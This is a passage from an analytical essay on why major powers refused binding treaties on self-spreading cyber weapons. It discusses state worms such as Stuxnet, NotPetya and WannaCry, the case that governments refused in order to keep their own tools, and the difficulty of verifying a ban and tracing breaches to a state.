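| Fanny (around 2008) | Removable drives, using a flaw that Stuxnet later used too | United States | Indirect: code and exploits in common with tools that researchers link to the NSA |
| Olympic Destroyer (2018) | Stolen passwords, inside networks used for the Winter Olympics in South Korea | Russia | Strong: charges against named officers, but no trial |
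| PlugX, USB variant (around 2020) | Removable drives, usually with a user clicking on a disguised shortcut | China | Fairly strong: American prosecutors say China paid the group that made it; China denies it |
| HermeticWizard (2022) | Local networks in Ukraine, carrying a program that wiped disks | Russia | Mostly circumstantial: it appeared as the full-scale invasion began |

Fanny was a spying tool. It created a hidden area on a USB drive, stored information there about computers with no internet connection, and picked up commands for them when somebody next plugged the drive into a connected machine. Kaspersky, the Russian company that described Fanny in 2015, did not name the NSA outright, but the Shadow Brokers' leak later strengthened the evidence linking Fanny to the agency.

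Code alone can mislead investigators about who wrote it. The developers of Olympic Destroyer planted false clues that pointed to North Korea. The U.S. Department of Justice says that two of the officers it accuses over NotPetya also developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, which disrupted thousands of computers that supported the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Of these four worms and the three described earlier, only WannaCry tried random addresses on the internet. The others spread through networks their operators had already entered, or on removable drives. Most of the states seem to have wanted self-spreading code to cover a particular part of the route to a target, not to infect as many machines as possible. The sample is biased because it leaves out worms that went unnoticed and those made by governments whose tools researchers have studied less.

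### What a government gets from self-spreading

The best-supported benefit of self-spreading code is that it can reach computers with no outside connection. A hacker cannot operate these computers remotely, so somebody has to carry the code in, and an agent who can do that is hard to recruit and easy to lose. The second version of Stuxnet replaced the agent by spreading through contractors who unknowingly carried it in. Fanny used a similar method for spying. This is a serious advantage for a government that wants to get at an isolated nuclear or military site.

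Self-spreading code can also keep working after its operators lose contact with it. Symantec notes that Stuxnet carried everything it needed for the sabotage, because the target computers were unlikely to have an outside connection. Copies on the same network could also pass updates to one another. Iran cut off connections to the attackers' servers in August 2010, but the copies already in place kept running.

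Speed is the third benefit, and it matters most when the aim is destruction. An intruder who moves by hand from one machine to the next gives defenders time to notice, whereas NotPetya could take over a network in minutes.

Scale is a weaker reason for building self-spreading tools than it appears, because a compromised software update can also reach thousands of organisations. NotPetya spread by itself inside each company, which multiplied the damage, but it first reached thousands of companies because the attackers controlled an update server. In 2020 Russian intelligence used the same approach without a worm, hiding a backdoor in updates from the American software firm SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organisations installed it, and the operators then picked the few they wanted to enter. This method is better for spying because the operators don't need to damage or even enter the other networks.

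*Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason* (Cobb and Lee, 2014) lists three reasons malware appeals to governments: it kills fewer people than conventional weapons, it works well for espionage, and it seems cheap. None of these depends on the malware spreading itself.

### What it costs

Self-spreading makes code easier to find. Langner estimates that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack. The later version was much less well hidden, because it carried several zero-day exploits and stolen security certificates, and behaved oddly enough to catch even a careless analyst's attention. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian company, found it in June 2010. It still contained the old payload, switched off, which gave analysts their best evidence of the target. Langner speculates that by then the attackers no longer minded discovery much, and that some of them may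 have seen a benefit in showing what they could do. This is possible, but losing access to the plant's staff is enough to explain the change.

Operators also lose control of self-spreading tools, though accounts differ on how much. Langner says the attackers could not have called Stuxnet off, because nothing in the code could disable it on a controller it had already infected. Kaminska and colleagues say the attackers most likely could have deleted it from computers outside the target and chose not to. Both accounts can be right. Symantec found a routine for removing Stuxnet from ordinary Windows computers, which could have worked on machines still in contact with the attackers but not on the controllers.

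The USB variant of PlugX stayed active after its operators lost interest in it. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over an address that infected machines were still contacting for commands. Over six months it saw requests from about 2.5 million internet addresses in some 170 countries. One computer can appear under many addresses, so this is not a count of infected machines. Anyone who controlled the address could have sent commands to every machine contacting it, and a criminal might have taken it over just as easily.

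Much of the harm from a self-spreading tool falls on people outside the state that releases it. NotPetya cut Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, off from its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. Some of the harm also falls on the state's own companies. NotPetya reached Russian firms, including the state-controlled oil company Rosneft. Cobb and Lee, citing earlier work, argue that developed countries have more to lose from malware because they depend more on their networks. If so, the United States had more reason than most countries to want worms restricted.

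The last drawback is reuse. Cobb and Lee point out that malware reaches the victim in working order, so the victim can take it apart and send it back. They were right about techniques. Within a few years of Stuxnet, criminals were routinely using stolen certificates, as it had, to pass malware off as legitimate software. Both authors worked for ESET, which sells protection against malware, and their paper openly argues against governments using malware. EternalBlue, three years after the paper, supported their warning better than anything they had cited. But any malware that a victim discovers carries this risk, and a leak can expose tools that the owner has never used. A worm increases the risk mainly by delivering copies to many more people.

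### A small part of what states do

Nobody outside government can measure what share of state operations use worms, because most operations are secret and the noisy ones are easier to find. The public record suggests the share is small. Interface lists 24 examples of state-backed activity that it considers irresponsible. It describes three as self-propagating malware that spread indiscriminately, and a fourth is evidently the Stuxnet worm, listed for the physical damage it caused. The rest include leaks of stolen emails, theft of health records, attacks on power grids and long-term footholds in American water and energy companies. Interface chose its examples to illustrate bad behaviour, so the list should, if anything, overrepresent worms.

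The Russian unit behind NotPetya is the one most associated with destructive worms. The U.S. Department of Justice attributes to it seven sets of operations from 2015 to 2019. Only two of these, NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer, are known mainly for code that spread by itself. The others were blackouts in Ukraine, interference in a French election, and attempts to break into the accounts or networks of Olympic officials, chemical weapons investigators and Georgian institutions. Much of this activity began with deceptive emails to people the unit had chosen.

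American practice seems similar. Cobb and Lee cite a 2013 Dutch newspaper report that the NSA had placed malware on 50,000 computers worldwide, and nothing they cite suggests that a worm put it there. They also noticed growing use of malware that does not copy itself, which avoids some control problems. Langner counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes in 2013, but public evidence links only a handful of them to worms.

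The factual premise of the self-interest explanation therefore holds, but only in a narrow form. The United States and Russia built worms, and China and North Korea very probably did too. The United States also had a specific use for them in reaching isolated networks, where other methods worked less well. But all four states far more often entered other people's computers quietly and stayed there. A treaty against offensive cyber programmes, or against keeping exploits, would have threatened their ability to do this, while a treaty against releasing worms with no limits on their spread would have left it almost intact.

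## Did governments refuse in order to keep their own tools?

The self-interest explanation rests on four premises:

1. The powers that refused binding limits had offensive cyber tools, including self-spreading code.
2. They valued those tools.
3. They saw that the proposed treaties would limit them.
4. They refused for that reason, and would otherwise have been more willing to sign.

The public record supports the first premise well. It supports the second for hacking tools in general, but less well for worms, which governments seem to have used rarely. The third is easy to believe, since a ban on all "information weapons" would obviously cover American ones. The fourth concerns motive, which outsiders mostly have to infer.

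The dates also don't fit a simple version of the argument. Russia raised the subject in 1998, about a decade before the earliest worms that researchers have linked to the United States. There may have been older ones that nobody found, but on the known evidence, the first American refusals protected the freedom to build such tools later rather than existing worms.

### What insiders have said about motive

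The most direct evidence comes from Richard Clarke, President Clinton's national coordinator for security, infrastructure protection and counterterrorism. In Clarke and Knake's *Cyber War* (2010), he accepts some of the blame for rejecting the early Russian proposal. He recalls thinking that it was largely propaganda and that nobody could verify such an agreement. He adds that the United States had not yet worked out what it wanted to do with cyberwar.

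Only the last of these reasons is about keeping tools, and it concerns tools the country might want in future. Clarke doesn't say which reason mattered most, or whether he would have agreed if verification had been possible. He was also writing a decade later and by then supported a treaty, so he had some reason to make the old policy look hasty. A *Wired* review quoted on the Berkman Klein Center's *Cyber War* page complained that the book has no footnotes or endnotes, which makes it hard to check. Still, he was admitting his part in a decision he had come to regret, which people don't usually invent.

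In October 2012 President Obama signed a secret order, Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which Edward Snowden leaked the following year. It told officials to identify foreign targets against which offensive cyber operations would compare well with other methods, and to build and maintain the means of attacking them. It also required presidential approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. The order is good evidence that the government valued offensive tools, but it doesn't show why diplomats refused a treaty. A president who wanted to approve serious operations himself probably also had little use for code that nobody could control.

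The US government's treatment of software flaws is similar evidence. Its agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret, which they wouldn't need if they always disclosed. The NSA, for example, long kept secret the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

James A. Lewis of the American think tank CSIS gives the clearest judgement on the UN talks in *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Lewis, who speaks for himself and not for the institute, says that "no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations" and that this shaped the talks. The major cyber powers kept discussion of cyberwar and espionage to a minimum. He also blames American opposition for the failure of the first expert group, and reports that some Western powers were not unhappy when Russia and China blocked references to the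 law of war, because the deadlock left them freer to act.

This last point matters because it concerns the law that Western governments said was sufficient. If Lewis is right, some of them were content to leave it vague. But he names no government and quotes no official, so this is one well-informed observer's interpretation.

Governments are still unwilling to give up offensive operations. Interface noted in December 2025 that American and British officials had publicly said they would carry out more of them.

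### Wanting to keep using the tools

Self-interest could have produced a refusal in three ways, and each would have taken a different offer to overcome. A government that wanted to go on using its tools would have needed an exemption for them. One that could not bargain over its tools because they were secret would have needed private talks, or a rule that didn't require it to describe them. One that expected its rivals to break a treaty that it obeyed would have needed a way to detect violations.

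Governments most want to keep their tools where espionage is involved. In Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)*, the Stanford researcher Herb Lin explains why it is hard to limit destructive tools alone. Intruders get in by the same technical methods whether they want to steal data or destroy it, so at first the victim can hardly tell which they intend. A state that accepted limits on destructive tools would therefore also have to limit its spying, and Lin thinks it highly unlikely that any state would agree to that.

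Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011) that the American government would not give away any of the NSA's tools for entering foreign networks. He wrote that it would also not give up offensive weapons without serious verification, and noted that nobody in Washington had publicly named a single operation the United States might stop in return for concessions from others.

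Even the American advocates of a treaty began by asking what their country should keep. Clarke and Knake proposed banning cyberattacks on civilian targets but allowing attacks on military targets and spying on anyone. Goldsmith wrote that this would have protected America's vulnerable private networks and preserved its lead in attacking military networks. He thought China would have gained little and lost a lot, because its civilian networks were reportedly more secure and mattered less to its military.

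The United States reached one limited deal with China, in September 2015. *Arms Control in Cyberspace?* (Litwak and King, 2015) reports that both governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help their own companies. According to Lewis, the deal implicitly left both free to spy for national security, and it collapsed within months because they disagreed about what national security covered. This fits the self-interest explanation well, because the American government agreed to restrict a practice it had complained about in others and kept the kind of spying it valued.

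One problem with treating the wish to keep offensive tools as the full explanation is that the United States also had strong selfish reasons to want limits, because it depended heavily on networks. In 2015 Obama said he wanted an international framework like the one for nuclear power "because nobody stands to gain", and at almost the same moment said of American hackers that "we're still the best at this". A leader who believes both might want a treaty or refuse one, depending on its terms.

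The other problem is that some of the people who had run American cyber operations were open to talks. General Alexander, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, called Russia's proposal in 2010 "perhaps, the starting point for international debate". According to the Belfer Center's *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (2021), Robert Papp, a former director of the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, later argued for a treaty with Russia, even one of limited duration. In the Wilson Center's *A Cyber Treaty With Russia*, Papp recalls that Cold War treaties gave experts from both sides a place to raise suspected violations, and says that negotiating them was a sign of strength. Neither man offered to give up American spying, but evidently neither thought that having good tools was a reason to avoid negotiating.

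### Bargaining over secrets

A government that won't admit it has a weapon can hardly offer to give it up. According to Good Authority, a political science site, American officials talked happily about cyber defence but were usually reluctant even to acknowledge that their country could carry out cyberattacks. The site explains that they thought threats of retaliation deter poorly when nobody can be sure who attacked, so they saw little benefit in advertising what their country could do, and some risk of encouraging others to arm.

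Goldsmith also argues that governments cannot safely define cyber weapons as precisely as arms treaties usually define the weapons they forbid. Describing a cyber weapon helps others build defences against it and may reveal how its owner spies. This would be a serious obstacle to any treaty that required states to declare or destroy their worms.

It is a much smaller obstacle to a rule about conduct. The US Department of Defense stated its wartime limit on uncontrolled viruses without revealing anything about its own code, and a peacetime rule could have used nearly the same words.

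Secrecy has not always prevented talks either. According to EastWest Institute's *When Does A Cyber Attack Mean War?*, American and Russian officials began meeting in secret in 1996 to work out common protocols for their cyber operations. If so, the two governments could discuss the subject privately two years before Russia took it to the UN. Lewis thinks the format of talks matters because states with advanced capabilities don't want to discuss them in front of companies, campaigners and governments that have none, and the UN forum has grown steadily more open. Secrecy therefore helps to explain why the UN produced so little, but not why the leading powers reached no agreement among themselves.

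### Obeying a treaty that rivals would break

Goldsmith quotes a colourful version of this fear from Stewart Baker, a former Department of Homeland Security official. Baker imagined American operators waiting for hours with their fingers over the "return" key while military lawyers argued about a treaty's drafting history. He thought everyone else would ignore the treaty because they wouldn't expect to be caught.

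James Van de Velde, who teaches at the US government's National Intelligence University, makes the same case more angrily in The Cipher Brief's *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*. He objects only to the voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure, which he thinks would constrain the "legalistic United States" and leave Russia free to cheat. He also predicts that if Russia found an American espionage tool in its networks and protested, the State Department would demand that American spies comply with the norm.

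Some evidence suggests that the United States holds back when others might not. Litwak and King report that in March 2011 the Obama administration considered opening the air campaign in Libya with a cyberattack on the country's air defences. It decided not to because it feared setting a precedent that Russia and others could use. A few weeks later it also turned down a cyberattack to blind Pakistani radar during the raid on Osama bin Laden.

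But Stuxnet was already sabotaging an Iranian plant in peacetime under the same administration. Lawyers had not stopped that government from acting, though it may have been more cautious than some of its rivals. The strongest statements of this fear also come from commentators, not from the diplomats who turned Russia down. Those statements show that the view was common among people close to the government, but not that it determined policy.

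This fear is also partly about verification, since someone who shares Baker's view might sign a treaty if he expected inspectors to catch rivals who cheated.

Unequal compliance would have mattered very little for a treaty banning worms with no limits on their spread. The United States had already said that such a worm would be unlawful in war, and if its lawyers are as strict as Baker and Van de Velde believe, they would be unlikely to approve one in peacetime. The treaty would therefore have added almost no new restrictions on the United States, while Russia would at least have had to violate it to release another NotPetya.

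### Why not ban worms that nobody can contain?

The self-interest explanation is weakest for a ban limited to uncontained worms, which American officials did not defend. Tom Bossert condemned NotPetya for its reckless spread. Although he was criticising a rival's weapon, his statement is some evidence against the explanation, because he objected to how the attackers built it, and the same objection would apply to an American worm built that way.

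People close to offensive work set similar limits. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) sets out how states should hack if they are going to do it anyway. Its four authors include a former intelligence professional and a security researcher who works with American government bodies. They wrote that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm", and they wanted states to give every worm clear boundaries on where it can go, a kill switch that the operator can use at any time, and checks that stop it running against prohibited targets.

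Adams and colleagues proposed norms for building worms more responsibly and did not want to ban them. They compared two spying campaigns to show what they meant by responsibility. The Russian operators behind SolarWinds disabled nearly all of their backdoors without using them. In a campaign that the White House blamed on China, hackers put backdoors with easily guessed passwords on any vulnerable Microsoft Exchange server they could find, so criminals could get in too. Adams and colleagues called the SolarWinds operation somewhat responsible, although its victims included the State Department and the Treasury.

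They also thought rivals would be more likely to accept this approach. Russia and China had no reason to believe that the United States would give up a powerful way of getting into networks. But American diplomats could credibly offer to give up careless techniques if Russia and China did too, because the United States had little use for them.

Interface reached a similar view in 2025. It lists seven "red flags", or signs that an operation has become irresponsible, and one of them, a lack or loss of operational control, includes worms without safeguards. The same flag covers agencies that operate without oversight, unsupervised contractors and patriotic hackers, and code that operators release without understanding it, including AI-written code. No treaty forbids badly controlled worms, but Interface suggests that a threatened state may be entitled to disable one before it does its full damage.

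All of these proposals would let the powers keep most of what they value, so wanting to protect their tools gives them little reason to object.

A binding rule would still have restricted governments' own tools to some extent, depending on how it was drafted. A kill switch normally needs a connection between the operator and the worm, but worms are most useful to a government against computers that its operators cannot reach remotely. Stuxnet would fail the test that Adams and colleagues set if Langner is right that nothing could disable it on a controller it had already infected.

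A treaty that required a working kill switch might have stopped the United States from using worms to reach isolated networks, the one use for which it had no good substitute, because a kill switch needs a connection. Target checks and expiry dates work without one, and Stuxnet already had both, so a treaty that accepted them instead would have restricted the United States very little. A government worried about its access to isolated networks could have asked for such a treaty, but nobody is known to have debated one.

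Even the cheaper version would have ruled out another NotPetya, so self-interest may explain Russian silence about a narrow rule better than American silence.

### Precedent, an unclear line and secrecy

A defender of the self-interest explanation can reply that a small limit might have led to larger ones. If the United States had signed any binding rule on code, other governments could have asked for rules on exploits and then on espionage.

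As the decision on Libya shows, American officials clearly worried about the precedent that an American attack would set for other states. That worry was a reason for restraint, but not for refusing treaties. Litwak and King describe negotiations with China in 2015 over a ban on peacetime attacks against each other's critical infrastructure, which the Obama administration hoped could become the basis for a wider international framework. No such treaty followed, but the administration was evidently willing to take some first steps towards one.

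The reply is stronger if the worry was specifically about binding rules. The agreements that the United States accepted in 2015, at the UN and with China, were political promises. Lewis says that a binding accord provokes an almost nervous reaction from the United States and its allies, partly because Russia proposed the idea. That would explain why they avoided a treaty on worms, even one that would have required them to give up little. But distrusting Russia and disliking binding agreements are different from wanting to keep worms.

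Another reply is that nobody could have clearly defined which worms to ban. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who once chaired the US National Intelligence Council, has pointed out that a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program. Goldsmith notes that a ban based on effects is no easier, because the effects of a cyberattack are unusually hard to predict. For example, Symantec's figures for Stuxnet show that two almost identical versions spread very differently. A government could therefore breach such a ban with a worm it believed was contained.

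Adams and colleagues partly avoid this by placing techniques on a spectrum of responsibility. They also say that one misfire does not prove a state irresponsible. This is sensible advice for a norm, but it is harder to put into a treaty, where a state needs to know when it has broken the law. Drafters could still have written a rule about design instead of effects, requiring code to include a target check and an expiry date, and asking investigators to look for both afterwards. Such a rule would have missed some dangerous worms and caught some fairly harmless ones, but it would clearly have covered NotPetya.

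An unclear rule also matters most to a government that expects to operate close to what the rule forbids. A state with no interest in worms would not care much whether the rule covered Stuxnet by mistake. The objection therefore reflects both a real drafting problem and self-interest, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of each.

The weakest reply is that governments could not discuss limits without exposing secret operations. Between 2010 and 2012, an American proposal to exempt worms that check their targets might have looked like a description of Stuxnet. But at the UN, Switzerland and the Netherlands raised the problem of uncontrolled operations without admitting to any, and Bossert could condemn NotPetya's design without discussing American code.

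Goldsmith's argument may give a simpler reason for the lack of a proposal. He argues that agreeing to give up something everybody knows you don't do "does not count as a concession that will induce reciprocity". Russia and China already assumed that the United States wouldn't release an uncontained worm, so an American promise not to do so would have won no concessions from them. The rule would have demanded little of the United States, but American diplomats had little reason to spend years on it because they couldn't use it to bargain. The trade-secrets deal with China is a partial exception, but Obama officials had been talking about sanctions on Chinese hackers before it was made, and it soon failed.

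This explanation still involves self-interest, but the United States would have neglected a narrow rule because it expected little in return, not because it wanted to protect a worm.

### Why did Russia sponsor a treaty?

Russia also had offensive tools, yet it spent 28 years proposing to ban them. Owning and valuing such tools is therefore not enough to make a state refuse limits.

Lewis's explanation is that Russia wanted to hold back the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind. Ford found support for this in statements by Russian officials, some of whom feared a cyber arms race that Russia could enter but probably not win. Here self-interest favours limits, because a state that expects to lose an arms race gains more by stopping it than it loses by giving up its own weapons.

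Weakness explains Russia's position in 1998 better than in later years. Russia became one of the most capable cyber powers, and prosecutors link its military intelligence service to some of the most damaging operations on record. If weakness had been the only motive, Russia's enthusiasm for binding rules should have faded as its abilities grew. It didn't, though Russian officials may have still believed they were behind.

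A more cynical possibility is that Russia never expected to keep the promise. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) argues that states have reason to negotiate treaties publicly when they can plausibly deny using the tools involved. A state can sign, quietly build the means to break the treaty, and gain an advantage over anyone who takes it seriously. Russia's record makes this believable. Its choice of negotiator shows that it understood the tools, but is little evidence of its intentions. World Politics Review's *Toward Cyber Arms Control with Russia* reports that Vladislav Sherstyuk, a physicist with experience in radio, cryptography and computing, led the team it sent to Washington, and a government that wanted a working treaty would also have sent somebody who understood the subject.

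Russia may also have valued the treaty mainly for what it would have done to foreign media and political criticism. It could then have accepted some limits on its hackers in exchange, or assumed that the hackers could get around those limits. Russia could also get credit for offering a treaty without giving anything up, because the other side was certain to reject it. These motives are compatible, and nobody outside the Russian government can say how much each one mattered.

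Self-interest seems to explain both why one state refused limits and why another proposed them, so it is a weak explanation unless it also rules out some behaviour. A more useful version is that each power supported limits that would restrict its rivals more than itself, and resisted limits that would do the reverse. The United States resisted a ban on all information weapons and agreed with China on trade secrets. Russia promoted a ban that would have covered foreign broadcasters, and in 2017 it helped to block wording on the law of war. If this version is right, the United States should have welcomed a binding rule against worms like NotPetya, which would have restricted Russia more than itself, but it is not known to have asked for one.

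## Could a ban have been checked and breaches traced?

Critics' frequent objection that nobody could enforce a cyber treaty combines two problems. Attribution is tracing a worm to whoever released it, and verification is checking that parties keep an agreement, including whether they hold what it forbids. After an outbreak, investigators have thousands of copies of the worm and often a rough idea of where it started. An inspector looking for a secret stock of worms has to find a few files that could be on any computer in the country and haven't done anything yet.

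A ban on releasing worms needs only attribution, which means victims have to show who launched the code that hit them. Under a ban on possession, members would have to check one another's stocks as well as trace any worm that got out to the state that had kept it.

People who write about cyber treaties sometimes confuse tracing an attack with checking what weapons a state holds. Burgers and Robinson (2018), in *Keep Dreaming*, argue that no form of cyber arms control would work, partly because members would have to trace cyber weapons to their source to catch cheats, which is notoriously hard. This is a fair objection to a ban on release. But a worm that has never left its owner's network leaves nothing to trace, so even perfect attribution would not let anyone check a ban on possession.

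### Checking what a government holds

In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), Borghard and Lonergan name four obstacles to such agreements. Both were research fellows at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point.

- Measuring strength: inspectors can count warheads or weigh a stock of nerve gas, but a government that deletes its code can produce it again. Many cyber weapons also work only against one particular system, so a count would mean little. Outsiders can judge the skill of a country's hackers more easily, but a treaty can hardly limit skill.
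- Uncertain effects: techniques change quickly and with little warning. Nuclear weapons took a long time to develop and rivals could often watch, which gave them time to adjust their agreements. A cyber treaty might be out of date almost at once.
- Monitoring: people can write malicious software almost anywhere, so a government would have to open all its networks to inspection, which Borghard and Lonergan find unthinkable. Spying is a poor substitute. A satellite can photograph a missile base from a distance, but a spy has to break into a network to check it, and the victim can't tell whether the intruder is monitoring compliance or preparing an attack.
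- Enforcement: a victim has to identify the cheat and convince the other members too. It may discover the breach long afterwards, and economic or military penalties are hard to match to damage that is only virtual.

A ban on releasing worms that have no limits on their spread would leave enforcement as the only serious obstacle. It wouldn't require balancing one arsenal against another or inspecting networks. Changing techniques would also matter less, because worms still spread by much the same steps that researchers described in 2003.

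A ban on possession would be even harder to monitor than this list suggests. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (Rogers, 2010), a paper for the US Air War College, points out that spying and attack tools overlap so much that a government could describe a forbidden weapon as a spying tool, which no treaty covers. Rogers also thought that monitoring might start an arms race, as members copied the weapons that others showed to inspectors.

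A worm is perhaps easier to recognise than most of these tools, because ordinary spying software doesn't need to copy itself. But Fanny, a spying tool, did copy itself, and a government could store the spreading code, the exploit and the payload separately.

### The risk of letting inspectors in

In principle, a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival inspect whatever it likes. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom do this, given how much they would save by not arming. They conclude that inspections for cheating also reveal other information that a rival can use.

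In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret, and another can respond by attacking it or arming in turn. A deal between them must meet a transparency requirement and a security requirement. The first is that monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it. The second is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements, and the two states go on arming although both would be better off with a deal.

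The transparency requirement can be written as a formula. For a deal without inspections, in which the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites, it is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arms and conflict, and all of that value could go to rewarding the state that complies. G is what a cheat gains from the new weapon, compared with being caught and punished. The attempt costs k, and δ reduces the value of anything in the next period. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

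Stored code does badly on this test because τ is so low. Coe and Vaynman say warships should be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and looks different from a merchant ship.

The model may even understate the difficulty. It assumes that a state will reveal a new weapon to gain bargaining power, and so expose its own cheating. But the owner of a worm has good reason to hide it, because rivals who saw it could defend against it. If it stays hidden, only the risk of detection deters cheating, and that risk is tiny for a few files on a secret network.

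On the other hand, the formula implies that a less valuable weapon needs less monitoring, since a modest chance of detection may be enough when G is small. Governments seem to have gained little from worms with no limits on their spread, so a ban on those worms would need much weaker checks than a ban on every hacking tool. A government that says it can't accept a ban without strict verification may therefore value the weapon highly, or think its rivals do.

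Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, shows how transparency can conflict with security. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. By 1996 it had suspended its banned programmes and had no such weapons to hide, but it believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States reportedly did infiltrate the UN inspection body. Without full inspections, Washington was never convinced that the programmes had ended.

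The United States and the Soviet Union worked around the same problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

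Code has no obvious equivalent sensor. A scanner would need a description of the forbidden worms to recognise them, and their owner would be very unlikely to supply one. The scanner would also have to run on the computers where a government keeps its war plans, diplomatic messages and spying tools. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state had complied. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the Iraqi case shows why they might not.

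### Why code is an extreme case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used as arms by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

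| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from 1970: the superpowers agreed limits that they could check from outside | Warships: naval powers agreed limits and relied on intelligence to check them |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: most states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons: no arms control agreement |

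Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this scheme the "dead zone". They also place drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and post-1970 space technology in it. Of these, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because of major verification problems.

This pattern supports the view that verification was a real obstacle, but it doesn't rule out self-interest. Armed forces are also reluctant to limit a technology they use everywhere, so either explanation predicts few treaties in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe don't claim that technology alone determines the outcome. Some of their best evidence comes from records of talks on anti-satellite weapons, where the Reagan administration said in 1984 that disclosing information through inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

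The UN cyber talks seem never to have reached bargaining over inspections, so no deal on worms is known to have failed over them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the general point that rivals must be open to a deal in principle before the technical means of enforcing it matter. The United States wasn't open to a treaty on Russia's terms. Its doubts about verification were well founded, because Russia wanted to ban the development of information weapons, but better inspections would not have removed its objections about censorship or Russian good faith.

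Offensive cyber programmes also contribute to the verification problem. Government networks hold many secrets unrelated to hacking that no government would want a rival to read. A government that also keeps valuable exploits there has even more to lose from an inspection. So a state that refuses to open its networks may be both protecting its hacking tools and raising a sound security objection.

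Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to limit behaviour instead of possession. Some advocates of a cyber treaty have proposed much the same. They argue that rivals had to monitor nuclear stockpiles in advance because a single strike could do enormous and irreversible harm. The victim of a cyberattack, they say, will usually survive to identify the attacker and respond, so nobody needs to monitor stockpiles of cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that under this approach states can respond only after the damage is done.

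### When would obeying a ban on release pay?

Suppose a state values the gain from covertly releasing a worm at 10 and the harm from being blamed at 40, and keeps the gain even if it is blamed. If the chance of blame is p, the state can expect 10 − 40p from releasing the worm and nothing from obeying the ban. Obeying is the better choice once p exceeds 10/40, or one in four. If the chance of blame were one in ten, the state would expect a net gain of 6 from releasing the worm, and if it were one in two, a net loss of 10.

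The numbers are invented, but they show that attribution doesn't have to be certain to deter a release. A country's hackers may get away with most of their operations and still have reason not to launch a worm that would attract a worldwide investigation.

Better attribution raises p, the chance of blame, but doesn't change the gain or the penalty. If the penalty is only 8, because the accused government can live with a few sanctions and expelled diplomats, it still benefits from releasing the worm even when exposure is certain. A treaty could help by raising the penalty, but only if victims were willing to use the legal remedies it gave them. If the penalty is 40 but the gain rises from 10 to 30, perhaps because the state is at war, the chance of blame has to exceed three in four to deter release.

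False accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose a state that obeys the ban still has a one in ten chance of being blamed for someone else's worm. It then expects to lose 4 even if it obeys, so obeying is the better choice only if a guilty state's chance of being blamed exceeds 35%. Coe and Vaynman likewise note that deals become harder to keep when monitoring produces more false alarms.

Such mistakes do happen. Burgers and Robinson describe Solar Sunrise, an investigation during the Clinton presidency in which American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into government computers. The intruders turned out to be four teenagers: two Americans, a Canadian and an Israeli. A state can also try to cause such a mistake, as the false clues in Olympic Destroyer show.

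### How quickly governments assigned blame

By 2017, governments had become much better at tracing self-spreading code. The WannaCry worm began to spread on 12 May of that year. The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack* says the press reported in June that the NSA had traced it to North Korea, and that British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October. The United States did the same on 18 December, just over seven months after the outbreak. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’ for the WannaCry Cyber Attack* (2017) reports that the White House adviser Tom Bossert wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that North Korea was "directly responsible".

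The British and American governments formally blamed Russia for NotPetya a little less than eight months after it appeared on 27 June 2017. Kaminska and colleagues record that on 14 February 2018 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published its assessment that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, and that the two governments made their formal accusation the next day.

Part of the delay over WannaCry was deliberate. Bossert said that a wrong accusation would have harmed national security more than a quick one would have helped it. eWeek reports that American officials compared the attackers' methods, tools and infrastructure, and reviewed classified information. At a briefing on 19 December, covered by WSKG's *U.S. Says North Korea Directly Responsible for WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, Bossert said that individual hackers are very difficult to trace but that in this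 case investigators had found "a concerted effort". If he is right, large state operations may be easier to attribute than small private ones, which would help a treaty that binds only states.

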